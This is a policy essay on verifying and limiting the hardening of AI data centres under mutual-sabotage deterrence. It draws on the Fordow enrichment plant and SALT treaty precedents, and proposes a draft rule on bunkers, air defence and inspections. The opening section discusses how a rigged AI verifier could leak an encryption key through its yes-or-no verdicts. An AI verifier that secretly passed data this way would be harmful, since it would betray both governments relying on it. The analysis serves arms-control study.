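Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a lab's code and commands on site and report only whether the lab was creating new destabilising models. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". Such an inspection would resemble a chemical test that shows only whether a listed substance is present.

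The advantage of a yes-or-no verdict is that it carries only one bit of information. If a hostile government rigged the verifier to leak a 256-bit encryption key through its monthly verdicts, the leak would take more than 21 years, and about half the verdicts would be wrong. A written report could leak the whole key at once. Hendrycks and colleagues would allow either a report or a verdict, but a lab worried about theft should insist on the verdict.

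Getting both governments to trust the verifier would be harder. The inspecting government might suspect that the host had altered it, or had shown it harmless code while running something else. The host might suspect that it contained a hidden transmitter. Both could examine the software beforehand, keep the machine on site, and destroy it after use. Chips that prove which software they are running would make it harder to show the verifier false code, provided both sides trusted the chips.

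The governments would also need to define "destabilising", and critics doubt that a rival could recognise dangerous progress in time. A limit on the computing power used for one training run would be easier to check than a judgement about danger, but it would not cover improvements made after training.

Wrong verdicts could be dangerous too. If 2 of 100 campuses are breaking the rules and the verifier judges each campus correctly 95 percent of the time, it would flag about seven, five of them innocent. A government that struck every flagged campus would therefore attack mostly innocent sites, and it would do better to have those campuses visited again.

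Hendrycks and colleagues think inspections by AI could still help in the far future, when AI development may need fewer chips or be less centralised. But an AI verifier can examine only the sites where someone has installed it. If it becomes easier to develop AI in small, undeclared buildings, inspections will depend more on finding those buildings first.

### Could an inspector steal a model?

Someone would have to install the verifier and count the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that human inspectors could inadvertently learn or leak secrets. Deliberate spying seems at least as likely. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with an official group of British scientists. A government choosing inspectors for its rival's best lab would be tempted to include an intelligence officer.

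Inspections threaten research secrets more directly than model weights. An inspector could not memorise the weights, but he might remember a training method he saw on a screen. He might also note where the guards stood, leave a listening device behind or befriend an employee who could later copy a drive.

The SL5 draft's rules on escorts, wireless devices and working in pairs already cover much of what a lab would need to admit an inspector. Inspectors would not count towards the two authorised people required in a room, so a team that split into three groups would need at least six authorised employees to accompany it.

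The inspectors could also test measuring instruments in advance and borrow them from the lab, so that they brought in no electronics of their own. Lab staff could search the inspectors as they left and then repeat the regular check for bugs. An inspector who only had to count racks could stay outside the weight enclave and look through the door.

It would also help to adopt the rule from chemical weapons inspections that no citizen of the accusing or inspected country may join the team. This would exclude the most obvious spies, though an ally's citizen could still pass on what they saw. It might also be hard to find enough neutral inspectors who understand frontier AI, since many people with that knowledge work for the labs.

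Inspections would still carry some risk with these precautions, but stealing the weights during a visit could become harder than stealing them through a recruited employee, who comes back every day. The precautions would protect research ideas less well if they are short enough for an inspector to remember.

### What governments should declare

Governments could begin with a confidential yearly list of the coordinates, owner, main users and electrical capacity of each AI data centre above an agreed size. Setting the threshold at 50 megawatts rather than 100 would cover a hidden 70-megawatt site, but it would also create more paperwork for ordinary commercial sites.

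Disclosure would reveal little about large campuses that a rival did not already know. A government with a small secret site, however, would lose its best protection against a strike. Disclosing such a site would help deterrence most, but the government would also have the strongest reason to cheat.

A list of AI sites shared with rivals would not need drawings of chillers and substations if satellites could see them, which is one argument for a ban on hiding construction. The list could include the hospitals or towns that share a site's power supply, so that a rival could avoid cutting them off. Governments should keep the details of shared power supplies from the public, because terrorists could use them to do the most harm.

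Floor plans, guard rotas and details of alarm systems should stay secret, because they would be very useful to a thief and a rival can threaten a campus without them. Labs might first check whether any of this is already online in their permit applications.

A government could also declare whether each site mainly trained models or served customers, and let inspectors or a tested verifier check the claim. It should not announce training schedules or methods. The rival would still be unsure how capable the next model was, but it would have less reason to bomb a data centre that only served customers.

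## Do states use security as a reason to fortify?

Satellites and inspectors can show that a state is burying something, but not why. A government that wanted to fortify its AI sites could give spies, terrorists or drones as the reason. A rival that counted on being able to disable those sites would have to decide whether to believe that explanation.

The closest well-documented precedent is Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran said it built inside a mountain to protect it from attack. The threat was real, but other governments also had good grounds to suspect a weapons plan. There is no documented case of a government or company using theft prevention as a pretext to fortify an AI site. Since 2026, however, Gulf states have had a genuine reason to fortify theirs, and fortification makes a site harder to destroy whatever the motive.

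### A spare plant near Qom

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and bombs typically need about 90 percent. The same machines, called centrifuges, can produce both, so outsiders can't tell from an enrichment plant alone what its owner wants it for.

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, in a letter that it was building an enrichment plant in addition to the one at Natanz. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) quotes the letter, in which Iran claimed a "sovereign right of safeguarding" sensitive facilities, including by "passive defense systems". Passive defense means protection without weapons, such as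 burial.

Four days later, the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building a secret plant, as Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) records. Western intelligence agencies already knew about the plant, even though it was inside a mountain. Several governments had given the IAEA detailed information about the design, which matched what its inspectors later found.

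Iran explained itself more fully in a letter of 28 October, writing that threats of military attack had grown and that it had therefore prepared "contingency centers" for various organisations. Because Natanz was among the threatened targets, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran had asked for one of these centres so that enrichment would continue if Natanz were bombed. The organization received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 and then began to build the plant.

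IAEA inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October and had access to every part of the facility. The plant was at an advanced stage of construction and matched the design information that Iran had just given them. It was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none had been installed yet. The inspectors still had questions about why Iran was building it.

### Why other governments suspected a weapon

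Iran had kept the plant secret for years. A rule it had accepted in 2003 required it to send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decided to build a nuclear facility. Iran stopped applying this rule in March 2007, a few months before it said the project began. It argued that an older rule applied, which normally required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA held that Iran could not drop the newer rule on its own, and that the late declaration made it harder to be confident there were no other hidden plants.

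The dates were also in dispute. Some governments told the IAEA that design work on the enrichment plant had begun in 2006, which would make Iran's chronology false. Commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006, but the images alone do not contradict Iran's account, since Iran said the site was an existing centre that it later gave to the nuclear programme.

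The plant's size seemed suspicious too. American officials said 3,000 centrifuges could make enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculated that they would need two years to make enough for one bomb at the rate Iran's machines were then working. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued that the plant by itself was too small for a commercial or military programme, or for a useful backup to Natanz, and so was probably one of several similar sites.

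The argument about backup is weaker than the rest. In early November 2009, Iran had installed almost 8,700 centrifuges at Natanz but was feeding uranium into only 3,936 of them. Fordow could have replaced about three quarters of the machines then in use. That would have been enough to keep enrichment going at a reduced rate, which is all Iran promised in its letter.

New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* called the facility's civilian purpose a "pretense" and said the IAEA was credulous to use Iran's name for it, which described it as a fuel plant. Common Dreams (2009) put Iran's decision to stop giving early notice in the context of American pressure. In December 2006, American media reported that the United States was sending a second aircraft carrier group to the Persian Gulf as a message to Iran, and the threats intensified in January.

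Both accounts may be partly right. A government that expects an attack and a government that wants a bomb both have reason to bury a plant and say nothing about it.

### The attack of June 2025

Iran started enriching uranium at Fordow in late 2011. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, it stopped and removed the nuclear material, but it resumed after the Americans withdrew in 2018. It had originally told the IAEA that the plant would enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent. By 2023 it was enriching to 60 percent there, and inspectors had found traces at 83.7 percent.

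Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 June 2025 but did not breach the underground halls at Fordow. On 22 June, American bombers dropped 12 GBU-57s there and two more on Natanz, according to PBS News' *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*. The 13.6-tonne GBU-57 is the United States' largest conventional bunker-buster. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) reports that it can penetrate about 60 metres of ground, while Fordow lay at least 80 metres down. The attackers got around this by using the plant's ventilation shafts.

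Officials immediately disagreed about the result. President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. The New York Times and CNN reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated, in a preliminary, low-confidence assessment, that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a matter of months. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said the damage was likely "very significant", according to UN News' *Iran-Israel crisis* (2025), and asked for access to check. Iran's foreign minister called the damage serious and heavy.

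These assessments partly measure different things. A strike can destroy a plant while the country keeps its enriched uranium, engineers and perhaps some spare centrifuges. In September 2025, Grossi said the attack had destroyed almost all the sensitive equipment at Fordow. He also said Iran could enrich its existing stockpile to 90 percent within weeks if it chose to.

Nobody outside Iran has been able to check the site since. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report from June, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the attacks, but the agency could not give the stockpile's current size or location. By then the United States and Israel had begun a second war against Iran. The report lists Natanz, but not Fordow, among the sites attacked in 2026.

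In October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). Satellites had shown some activity at Fordow early in the year, but the IAEA couldn't tell what it was. On 13 November, the agency was still asking for its inspectors to return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Fordow therefore seems to be out of action, but the uranium's location is unknown.

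A strike on an AI project could end in much the same way, with the chips destroyed and the weights somewhere else.

### Did depth buy time or invite attack?

Almost sixteen years passed between Iran's first letter about Fordow and the American bombing of the site. Fordow's depth explains only part of that delay. Natanz was easier to hit, and nobody bombed it before June 2025 either. There was also less reason to attack Fordow during the several years when it was not enriching uranium.

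The clearest evidence that depth helped comes from the nine days before the American strike. Israel, a regional enemy, could damage other sites, but it needed a great power's bombs to reach the halls inside the mountain at Fordow.

It also gave that great power a specific target to design against. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that specializes in underground targets, first saw intelligence about the site in 2009. According to the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (2025), two of the agency's officers studied it. Experts then made hundreds of test shots for the "single purpose" of destroying this target, Caine said, according to The National's *Pentagon details US strike on Iran nuclear sites* (2025).

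It is harder to show that depth caused the attack. The United States also struck Natanz and Isfahan, so a shallower Fordow would probably have been attacked too. Depth seems to have affected which weapon the Americans used more than whether they attacked.

Iran has kept building underground. After suspected Israeli sabotage of an above-ground workshop at Natanz in 2020, it announced an underground replacement nearby. The complex, known as Pickaxe Mountain, lies beneath granite, perhaps 80 to 100 metres down. CSIS found that its roads were busier in 2026 than in any earlier year and that Iran had strengthened the tunnel entrances. Construction continued even after Iran agreed in June to keep its nuclear programme as it was. In July, Trump said the United States would be hitting the area "pretty soon", although, judging by the images, the complex could not yet enrich uranium. CSIS doubts that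 even GBU-57 bombs would be certain to destroy it. The unfinished bunker did attract a threat, but during a war and in a country whose other nuclear sites the United States had already bombed.

Iran needed Fordow to survive for as long as it wanted to enrich uranium. A state seeking dominance through AI might need burial to protect its chips only until it had finished training one decisive model, so a few years could be enough. But its rivals would not have to start from nothing, as the Americans did in 2009, because the bombs and the experience of using them already exist.

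### A true reason can still be incomplete

Iran said it buried Fordow because its enrichment plants might be attacked, and they later were. The attacks don't prove the reason was sincere in 2007, but they make it hard to dismiss as an invention. The threats were public at the time, and a backup in a mountain was a sensible response to them.

Iran would have had a defensive reason to fortify a civilian programme, a weapons programme, or a programme designed to keep the choice open. Its later enrichment to 60 percent is evidence for the last two, although this came after the agreement had broken down and Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. Most likely, Iran wanted both protection from attack and an unstated option to build a bomb.

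Iran has since used the same argument to keep inspectors away. In February 2026, it told the IAEA that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations" while it remained under threat. This reason is also partly credible, because a government that has just lost a plant to precise bombing may not want more foreigners to see its next plant. CSIS thinks the attackers of Fordow had detailed intelligence, possibly including blueprints, though it does not suggest that inspectors supplied any.

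A single measure can have two explanations. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes changes that made another set of tunnels near Natanz harder to enter. Iran may have made them to protect the tunnels from attack or to obstruct any inspectors it eventually admits.

### The security dilemma

A state faces a security dilemma when the steps it takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The other states respond with precautions of their own, and all of them may end up in more danger even if none wanted a war. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the best-known analysis of this dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

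Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. When they can tell, a peaceful state can protect itself without threatening others, and an aggressive state reveals its aims by acquiring offensive measures. The most dangerous case is when attack is easier and the two kinds of measures look alike, because even peaceful states must then prepare as though their neighbours were hostile.

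Under MAIM, a bunker may be the most alarming thing a state can build, because it protects the project that rivals fear. Fortifications are usually among the easiest measures to recognise as defensive, since they can't be used to invade another country, but here a rival has to judge whether the owner wants to stop terrorists or to seek dominance without interruption.

A bunker is weaker evidence that a state is preparing a bid if many innocent states would build one too. To use invented numbers, suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state is preparing a bid, and that a state preparing one would be 90 percent likely to bury its main site. If only 5 percent of innocent states would do the same, seeing a buried site should raise the rival's estimate to 67 percent. If 60 percent of innocent states would bury theirs because they fear drones, the estimate should rise only to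 14 percent. A real and widespread threat therefore makes fortification easier to excuse and harder to interpret.

The same reasoning suggests that some measures should cause more alarm than others. After the 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf, many owners have reason to want jammers or a stronger roof, but few have reason to put a gigawatt of chips deep inside a mountain.

### Would a thief explain it?

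An owner might use theft prevention as an excuse to fortify, but a rival can check this fairly easily by asking which method of theft a measure would block. Searching staff as they leave passes this test easily, but an interceptor missile doesn't prevent any kind of theft. If a measure fails, the owner must have some other reason for it, although that reason may be honest.

The table applies the test to measures that data centre owners have adopted or considered since 2025.

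| Measure | Who | Main reason | Would theft prevention explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric checkpoints, guards and robot dogs | American operators | Rising physical and digital threats | Yes |
| Private electrical substations | Some American operators | Threats to outside suppliers | Hardly; they mainly protect against sabotage and power cuts |
| Drone interceptors and jammers | UAE, planned | Iranian attacks | No |
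| Blast-resistant concrete | UAE, probable | Iranian attacks | No |
| Underground halls | UAE, under consideration | Iranian attacks | Hardly; a guarded building above ground would do |
| A converted wartime bunker in Gothenburg | Bahnhof, a Swedish internet company | Security and resilience "even if the worst happens" | Partly; thick walls and few entrances hinder burglars |

In the United States, most of the new spending is on measures that would also hinder a thief. Bloomberg Government reports that the FBI has increased its contact with data centre owners, and that some former officials, lawyers and people in the industry want security closer to that of nuclear power plants. At a House hearing in April 2026, experts asked the federal government to do more to prevent attacks. Owners still set most of their own security requirements. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an industry association, more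 than half of data centre professionals named human threats, from inside or outside, as the biggest risk.

A rule modelled on security at nuclear plants would need close reading, because preventing theft would justify armed guards and staff checks but only partly justify heavy barriers against truck bombs. Among those who want much tighter security, Harris and Harris openly cite sabotage as well as theft, so they are not using theft as a cover.

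The United States has also buried computers to protect them from attack rather than theft, at the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado, which has operated since 1967. Miller describes it as a granite fortress built to keep military command working after a nuclear attack, and notes that countries at war have recently moved their own command systems underground. A government that used AI in military command could make the same case for a bunker. The case would be much stronger for a small site that ran finished models than for a campus that trained new ones.

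The UAE has the most extensive plans and the most obvious reason for them, since Iranian drones have hit data centres on its territory. Preventing theft would explain almost none of what it is considering, and after those strikes it doesn't need to cite theft. Its plans are known mainly from Reuters' unnamed sources, so they are not an official justification that anyone can hold the government to. Most of the planned defences seem suited to drones and missiles from a regional enemy, so they might worry Iran a good deal but a great power only a little. Halls inside mountains would worry a great power more, especially if they held chips for training frontier models as well as the military data that officials have discussed.

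Since 2025, no Chinese official or company appears to have publicly cited espionage, terrorism or drones as a reason to guard, bury or defend an AI data centre. Huawei's large campus at Horinger stands in the open, and its buildings can be counted in commercial satellite images. China may be fortifying other sites in secret, but there is no public evidence of that.

None of the three has a documented case of pretext. To document one, somebody would need internal plans or a public claim that something that would not stop thieves, such as air defence, was meant to prevent theft. Internal plans may never come out, but false claims about visible construction would be easier to catch.

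An owner who wants to fortify has little need to lie about thieves, because drones are a better excuse. They are a real danger, and stronger roofs, interceptors and even burial all make sense against them. If AI sites stop being vulnerable to rivals, it may happen through a series of such precautions, each taken for a good reason. A rule that allowed fortification whenever the owner's reason was true would permit all of them.

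## Could a rule allow locks and guards but forbid bunkers?

Governments could agree on a rule that lets labs guard their models but not bury their data centres. The rule would work best if it depended on measurements of the buildings rather than the owner's reasons, because an owner who fears drones can honestly justify almost any fortification.

Such a rule would work best against bunkers, which take years to build and usually leave large heaps of rock. It would work less well against air defences, which an army can move in quickly, and against thick walls, which satellites can't measure once the roof is on.

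The closest precedent is a dispute from the 1970s. The United States put shelters over some of its missile silos to keep out the weather, and the Soviet Union accused it of hiding the silos.

### Motives or measurements

A ban by purpose might forbid states to give an AI site any protection meant to defeat a military strike. This would cover methods nobody has thought of yet, and an owner could not escape it by stopping just short of a numerical limit. But to enforce it, a rival would have to prove what the owner intended. For example, the same blast-resistant concrete would be legal if the owner was worried about drones but illegal if the owner was worried about missiles.

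A ban by features would instead limit things an inspector could measure. The limits in the table are placeholders that military engineers would have to replace. A blast pressure of 70 kilopascals is enough to wreck most ordinary buildings.

| Feature | Possible limit | What satellites can see | What needs a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth cover | 2 metres of soil, rock or concrete above the chips | Digging and heaps of rock | The final depth |
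| Blast rating | Walls and roof that fail above 70 kilopascals | Perhaps the thickness of walls before the roof is on | Steel reinforcement, building records |
| Air-defence missiles | None that can protect the site from missiles | Launchers in the open | Launchers in sheds |
| Duplicate power and cooling | None underground | Trenches and shafts during construction | Hidden rooms and cables |

Satellites are most useful during construction. Workers would have to dig out about 300,000 cubic metres of rock, or 20,000 lorry loads, to make a hall 10 metres high with room for all of Colossus 2's racks. Once they had taken the rock away and closed the entrance, the only way to find out how deep the hall was would be to visit it.

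A fixed distance would be a poor way to limit air defence. If the rule banned launchers within 50 kilometres, a state could place a longer-range battery 51 kilometres away and still cover the site. A better rule would ban any battery that can defend the site, wherever it stands. But that would ban batteries protecting a nearby city if they can also cover the site, so governments would have to build large campuses away from defended cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

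Too much precision can also invite the other side to design around a limit, as Sidney Graybeal, who had handled treaty complaints for the United States, warned in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). General language often makes it easier to challenge what the other side does. In 1972, for instance, American negotiators wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. They could not get a limit on missile volume, so they settled for one on silo size. This kept the huge SS-9 out of smaller silos, but not the new SS-19, which was also larger than the Americans wanted.

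Judging a structure by its purpose can work if there is enough time. In 1973, the United States noticed new Soviet silos that would have been illegal if built for missiles. The Soviet Union said they were hardened posts for controlling launches. The Americans gathered more intelligence and accepted the explanation in early 1977. Countries enforcing an AI rule could not wait that long, since the Colossus 2 data center went from cleared land to 946 megawatts in less than sixteen months.

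### The shelters over the silos

In May 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement limiting long-range missiles. Each side would use its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, to check the other's compliance. Article V of the Interim Agreement, which the National Academies reproduce, banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The ban did not require either side to change its current construction practices.

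From 1962, the United States covered its Minuteman missile silos with shelters of 300 or 700 square feet while it built or modernised them. In 1973, it switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet for work to modernise and harden the silos. Four to twelve of these were up at any time, and each stayed up for between ten days and four weeks, depending on the weather.

The Soviet Union called the silo shelters deliberate concealment, and the United States replied that they only protected the work from the weather. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a roof that keeps snow off a silo also hides it from a satellite. Article V banned only deliberate concealment, which made the complaint hard to settle. The exception for current practices did not settle it either, because the Americans had long used shelters, but not such large ones.

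The complaint went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had set up in December 1972 to discuss compliance. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, who met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission had no judge, so a complaint ended only when both sides were willing to drop it.

In early 1977, the two sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, and the United States shrank its own by almost 50 percent. The Soviet Union said the smaller shelters still impeded verification. The United States replied that it had always complied and did not need to do more. In November 1978, during talks on a second treaty, SALT II, Soviet negotiators again objected that the shelters made it harder to distinguish Minuteman II silos from those for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads. The United States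 stopped using the shelters in May 1979.

SALT II, which the two leaders signed the next month, kept the ban on deliberate concealment. It defined this as measures taken deliberately to hinder or impede verification, which still required a judgement about motive. But the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* also contains a separate rule that "no shelters which impede verification" may stand over missile silos. This rule applied whatever the owner's motive, even if the shelter was only meant to keep off snow.

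The new wording was an improvement, but it left the meaning of "impede" open to argument. The two sides had already agreed on much the same principle in 1977, then disagreed about whether the smaller shelters met it until the shelters were removed. A rule for AI sites should therefore limit how much of a building an owner may cover and for how long.

The SALT II wording was never tested as binding law. In January 1980, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and it was still unratified three years later.

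This history comes mainly from a July 1979 State Department report, written when the administration wanted senators to approve SALT II. A critical paper, *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, alleges a "massive" Soviet campaign of camouflage and concealment after 1972. The State Department acknowledged that Soviet concealment increased substantially in 1974, but said it never prevented verification. American officials had less reason to exaggerate the Soviet complaint about American shelters, and Graybeal considered it the only legitimate complaint the Soviet Union raised.

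### A draft rule

A rule for AI sites could combine measurable limits with a general clause for whatever the limits miss. It might apply to any site that draws more than 50 megawatts:

1. Owners may use locks, guards, searches, isolated networks and shielded rooms.
2. No more than 2 metres of soil, rock or concrete may lie above the chips.
3. Walls and roofs may not withstand a blast pressure above 70 kilopascals.
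4. The power and cooling equipment that the chips need must stand above ground, where satellites can see it.
5. No air defence may protect the site from missiles, except for a small declared number of interceptors.
6. Nobody may hide the site from satellites in a way that prevents them from checking these limits, whatever the cover is for.
7. No state may get round these limits in any other way.

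The sixth clause follows the SALT II rule on shelters. An owner who needed a tent during a storm could put it up for a few days and let the other side inspect the work afterwards. The last clause resembles a promise in SALT II not to circumvent the treaty.

An owner might try to escape the rule by building twenty bunkers of 49 megawatts each. Together they would draw 980 megawatts, more than Colossus 2, but none would reach the threshold. Governments could count bunkers with a shared owner or power supply as one site, though a determined owner could get around this with shell companies and separate power lines. Even then, the owner would have trouble training one model across all twenty.

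Another owner might put his chips on the ground floor of a tall building. Ten concrete floors, each 30 centimetres thick, would total 3 metres and break the second clause. He could instead use fewer floors and fill them with water tanks or steel, which the clause does not list. A rival could still complain under the last clause, and the two governments could then add water and steel to the list.

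The owner could also build flats beside the campus, so that any strike would kill hundreds of people. This would break none of the physical limits, yet it might deter an attacker better than concrete would. The rule should therefore set a minimum distance between new campuses and homes, and forbid new housing within that distance.

### Defences against terrorists and small states

Few owners would accept a rule that left a campus worth tens of billions of dollars open to attack by anyone with a cheap drone. Leaving it open to terrorists would not help great powers deter each other, and owners of data centres in the Gulf have good reason to fear attack by a regional enemy. The rule should allow nets, jammers and short-range weapons that can stop drones but not missiles.

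The drawback of this exception is that the owner's defences would stop an attack by a few drones, which a great power might prefer to a missile because they would do less damage. But banning those defences would also leave the site open to terrorists, who would not care whether the owner was making a bid for dominance.

Defence against a small state's missiles is harder to allow, because an interceptor that stops them may also stop a great power's. A limit on the number of interceptors could help. If the owner may have 24 and fires two at each incoming missile, he can engage twelve missiles, so a great power that fires thirteen should get at least one through. The 24 interceptors might still defeat a small attack by a weaker enemy. The ABM Treaty made a similar compromise by limiting missile defences without banning them.

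The owner could cheat by keeping spare interceptors in a nearby depot. SALT II dealt with the same problem for offensive missiles by banning rapid reloading and the storage of extra missiles at launch sites. A rule for AI sites should count every interceptor within a few hours' drive, though an army could still bring more from farther away.

He could also improve his drone defences until they could stop missiles. The United States had a similar worry after SALT I. The ABM Treaty banned the testing of ordinary air-defence radars against long-range missiles. In April 1972 the Americans stated that this ban did not cover radars used only for safety or measurement at test ranges. In 1973 and 1974 they saw signs that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system was tracking long-range missiles. The Soviet Union replied that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety or measurement.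 Graybeal thought the 1972 American statement "may have hurt us".

The radar activity stopped soon after the United States complained. The Americans also judged that to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence, the Soviet Union would have needed both many more tests and visible changes to the rest of the system. An exception for drone defence should therefore depend on what a weapon can hit and how its owner has tested it, rather than on its stated purpose.

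### Mines, shielded halls, soldiers and air bases

A company that puts servers in an old mine may say it wants the cool air. This can be true of a small site, but it is a poor explanation for a gigawatt of chips. The rule should forbid any mine site above 50 megawatts, even if the owner is sincere, and allow smaller ones. A company could get around this limit by fitting out a huge mine, using a small part of it, and adding chips later. Inspectors could not detect this by looking for digging, because the mine has already been dug. They should therefore limit the power lines and cooling equipment that serve the mine, not just count the racks in use.

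Windowless, shielded halls are a normal part of theft protection, so the rule should allow them. They would not reduce what satellites can see inside, since an ordinary roof already blocks the view. But an owner could hide a much thicker wall behind the metal shielding. Inspectors could check for this by visiting the empty building before workers fit the shielding and before any model arrives, when there would be little for a spy to steal. The owner might still add armour after the visit, so later inspections would have to sample the walls. Thiergart and colleagues would vary the construction rules with the threat, so a lab could not cite their draft alone as proof that it needed a particular wall.

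Military guards are acceptable if they carry only the weapons that civilian guards would need to stop intruders. The rule should limit guards' equipment but allow them to be soldiers, because some countries use soldiers for work that police or contractors do elsewhere. However, a strike that killed soldiers might be more likely to start a war than one that hit an empty building. A government could exploit this by posting a large garrison at the site, or by inviting an ally's troops to guard it so that an attacker would risk war with the ally too. The rule could cap the number of troops and exclude foreign ones, but only a ban on soldiers would remove the problem.

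Governments should ban large AI campuses on bases with combat aircraft or missile defences, but allow them on other military land. A base may have fighters and missile defences for reasons unrelated to AI, but they would also protect the campus. A rival's attack on the data centre could also look like an attempt to destroy the air force. A state could get around the ban by building the campus first and then moving an air force unit in beside it. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover new military units near existing campuses, which a government might refuse because it limits where it can put its own forces.

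### Notice, complaints and consequences

Even a well-written rule would fail if a rival discovered a bunker only after the roof was on. Owners should announce a new campus or a major extension at least 90 days before they start digging, and give the other government drawings of the outer walls, roof and foundations. The drawings need not show the alarms or the rooms that hold model weights. Iran declared its Fordow enrichment plant late, which made it harder to believe its explanation that the plant was buried for protection from attack, even though the threat to its nuclear sites was real.

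The governments would also need a forum for complaints. The SALT commission let either side raise ambiguous situations as well as outright violations, send messages between meetings and call special sessions. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy had helped the commission work. He said Soviet officials would tolerate blunt accusations in private but reacted badly when Americans called them cheats in public.

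Buchheim was defending his own institution, but some outsiders also thought it useful. *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, praised the commission's work on ambiguous provisions. Pringle reported in *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty*, in April 1983, that by publicising its charges, the Reagan administration was abandoning a decade of successfully settling disputes in private. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that public allegations of cheating made useful talks in the commission even harder. Such a forum therefore depends on governments that want the agreement to survive.

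An AI commission would have to work faster. The large silo shelters and their smaller successors were in use for about six years, and an AI campus could be out of date in that time. The rule could require an answer within two weeks, a visit within a month, and a halt to work on the disputed part of the building in the meantime.

The rule should also state what happens if the owner is at fault. In early 1976, the Soviet Union admitted that it had not finished dismantling 41 old missile launchers on time. The United States demanded that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the work was complete. The Soviet Union agreed and promised to finish by 1 June. The State Department says the Soviet Union kept both promises, although the columnist Jack Anderson reported that the work continued until October.

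The American demand suited the violation because it stopped the Soviet Union from gaining new launchers while keeping the old ones. The equivalent for an AI site would be to bar the owner from connecting more chips until the extra concrete or interceptors were removed. If the owner refused, the other side could suspend its own obligations. The rule should not make a missile strike the penalty for these violations, since that could turn a dispute over construction into a war.

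An owner could still leave the agreement. SALT II would have let either side withdraw after six months' notice if it explained which extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Burying a gigawatt campus would take far longer than that, so rivals would have time to respond before a bunker was ready. However, the owner could easily surround the campus with air defences during the notice period.

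## Is leaving AI labs unhardened a workable policy?

A ban on bunkers makes sense only if governments have reason to leave their AI sites open to attack. Critics of MAIM doubt that they do. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several of these critics in September 2025.

Leaving AI labs unhardened is workable for the next few years, mainly because burying a large site takes so long that governments have little choice. Many of the published objections concern MAIM's threats and warning signs, and would be just as serious whether or not labs were hardened. Two others do more to weaken the case for leaving labs exposed, namely that China may not dare to use its long-range missiles against American sites and that large sites may matter less as training gets cheaper.

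### A fact that may not last

Hendrycks and Khoja treat AI labs' exposure to attack mostly as a fact. They argue that today's AI projects are easy to sabotage, and that fixing this soon would take so much effort that a state would fall behind in AI.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), thinks the MAIM paper confused readers by defending two separate conclusions. It argued that rivals will restrain each other by sabotage whether or not anyone plans it, and that governments should try to make this arrangement stable. The commenter who replied on the paper's behalf under Wildeford and Delaney's article concedes that it could have been clearer. The commenter holds that AI projects are vulnerable today and that states should work to keep them vulnerable as the technology changes.

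Delaney puts rough numbers on the first conclusion. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he thinks China is 60 percent likely to attack American AI projects hard enough to delay them by six months, and if China attacks, the United States is 60 percent likely to back down. Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that China attacks and the United States backs down. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, leading to a confrontation.

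These are one person's guesses, and his readers disagreed with them in both directions. One saw a 90 percent chance that China would be worried enough to sabotage American AI. Another thought elderly party leaders, reassured by their own technology companies, were unlikely to believe that superintelligence would end their rule.

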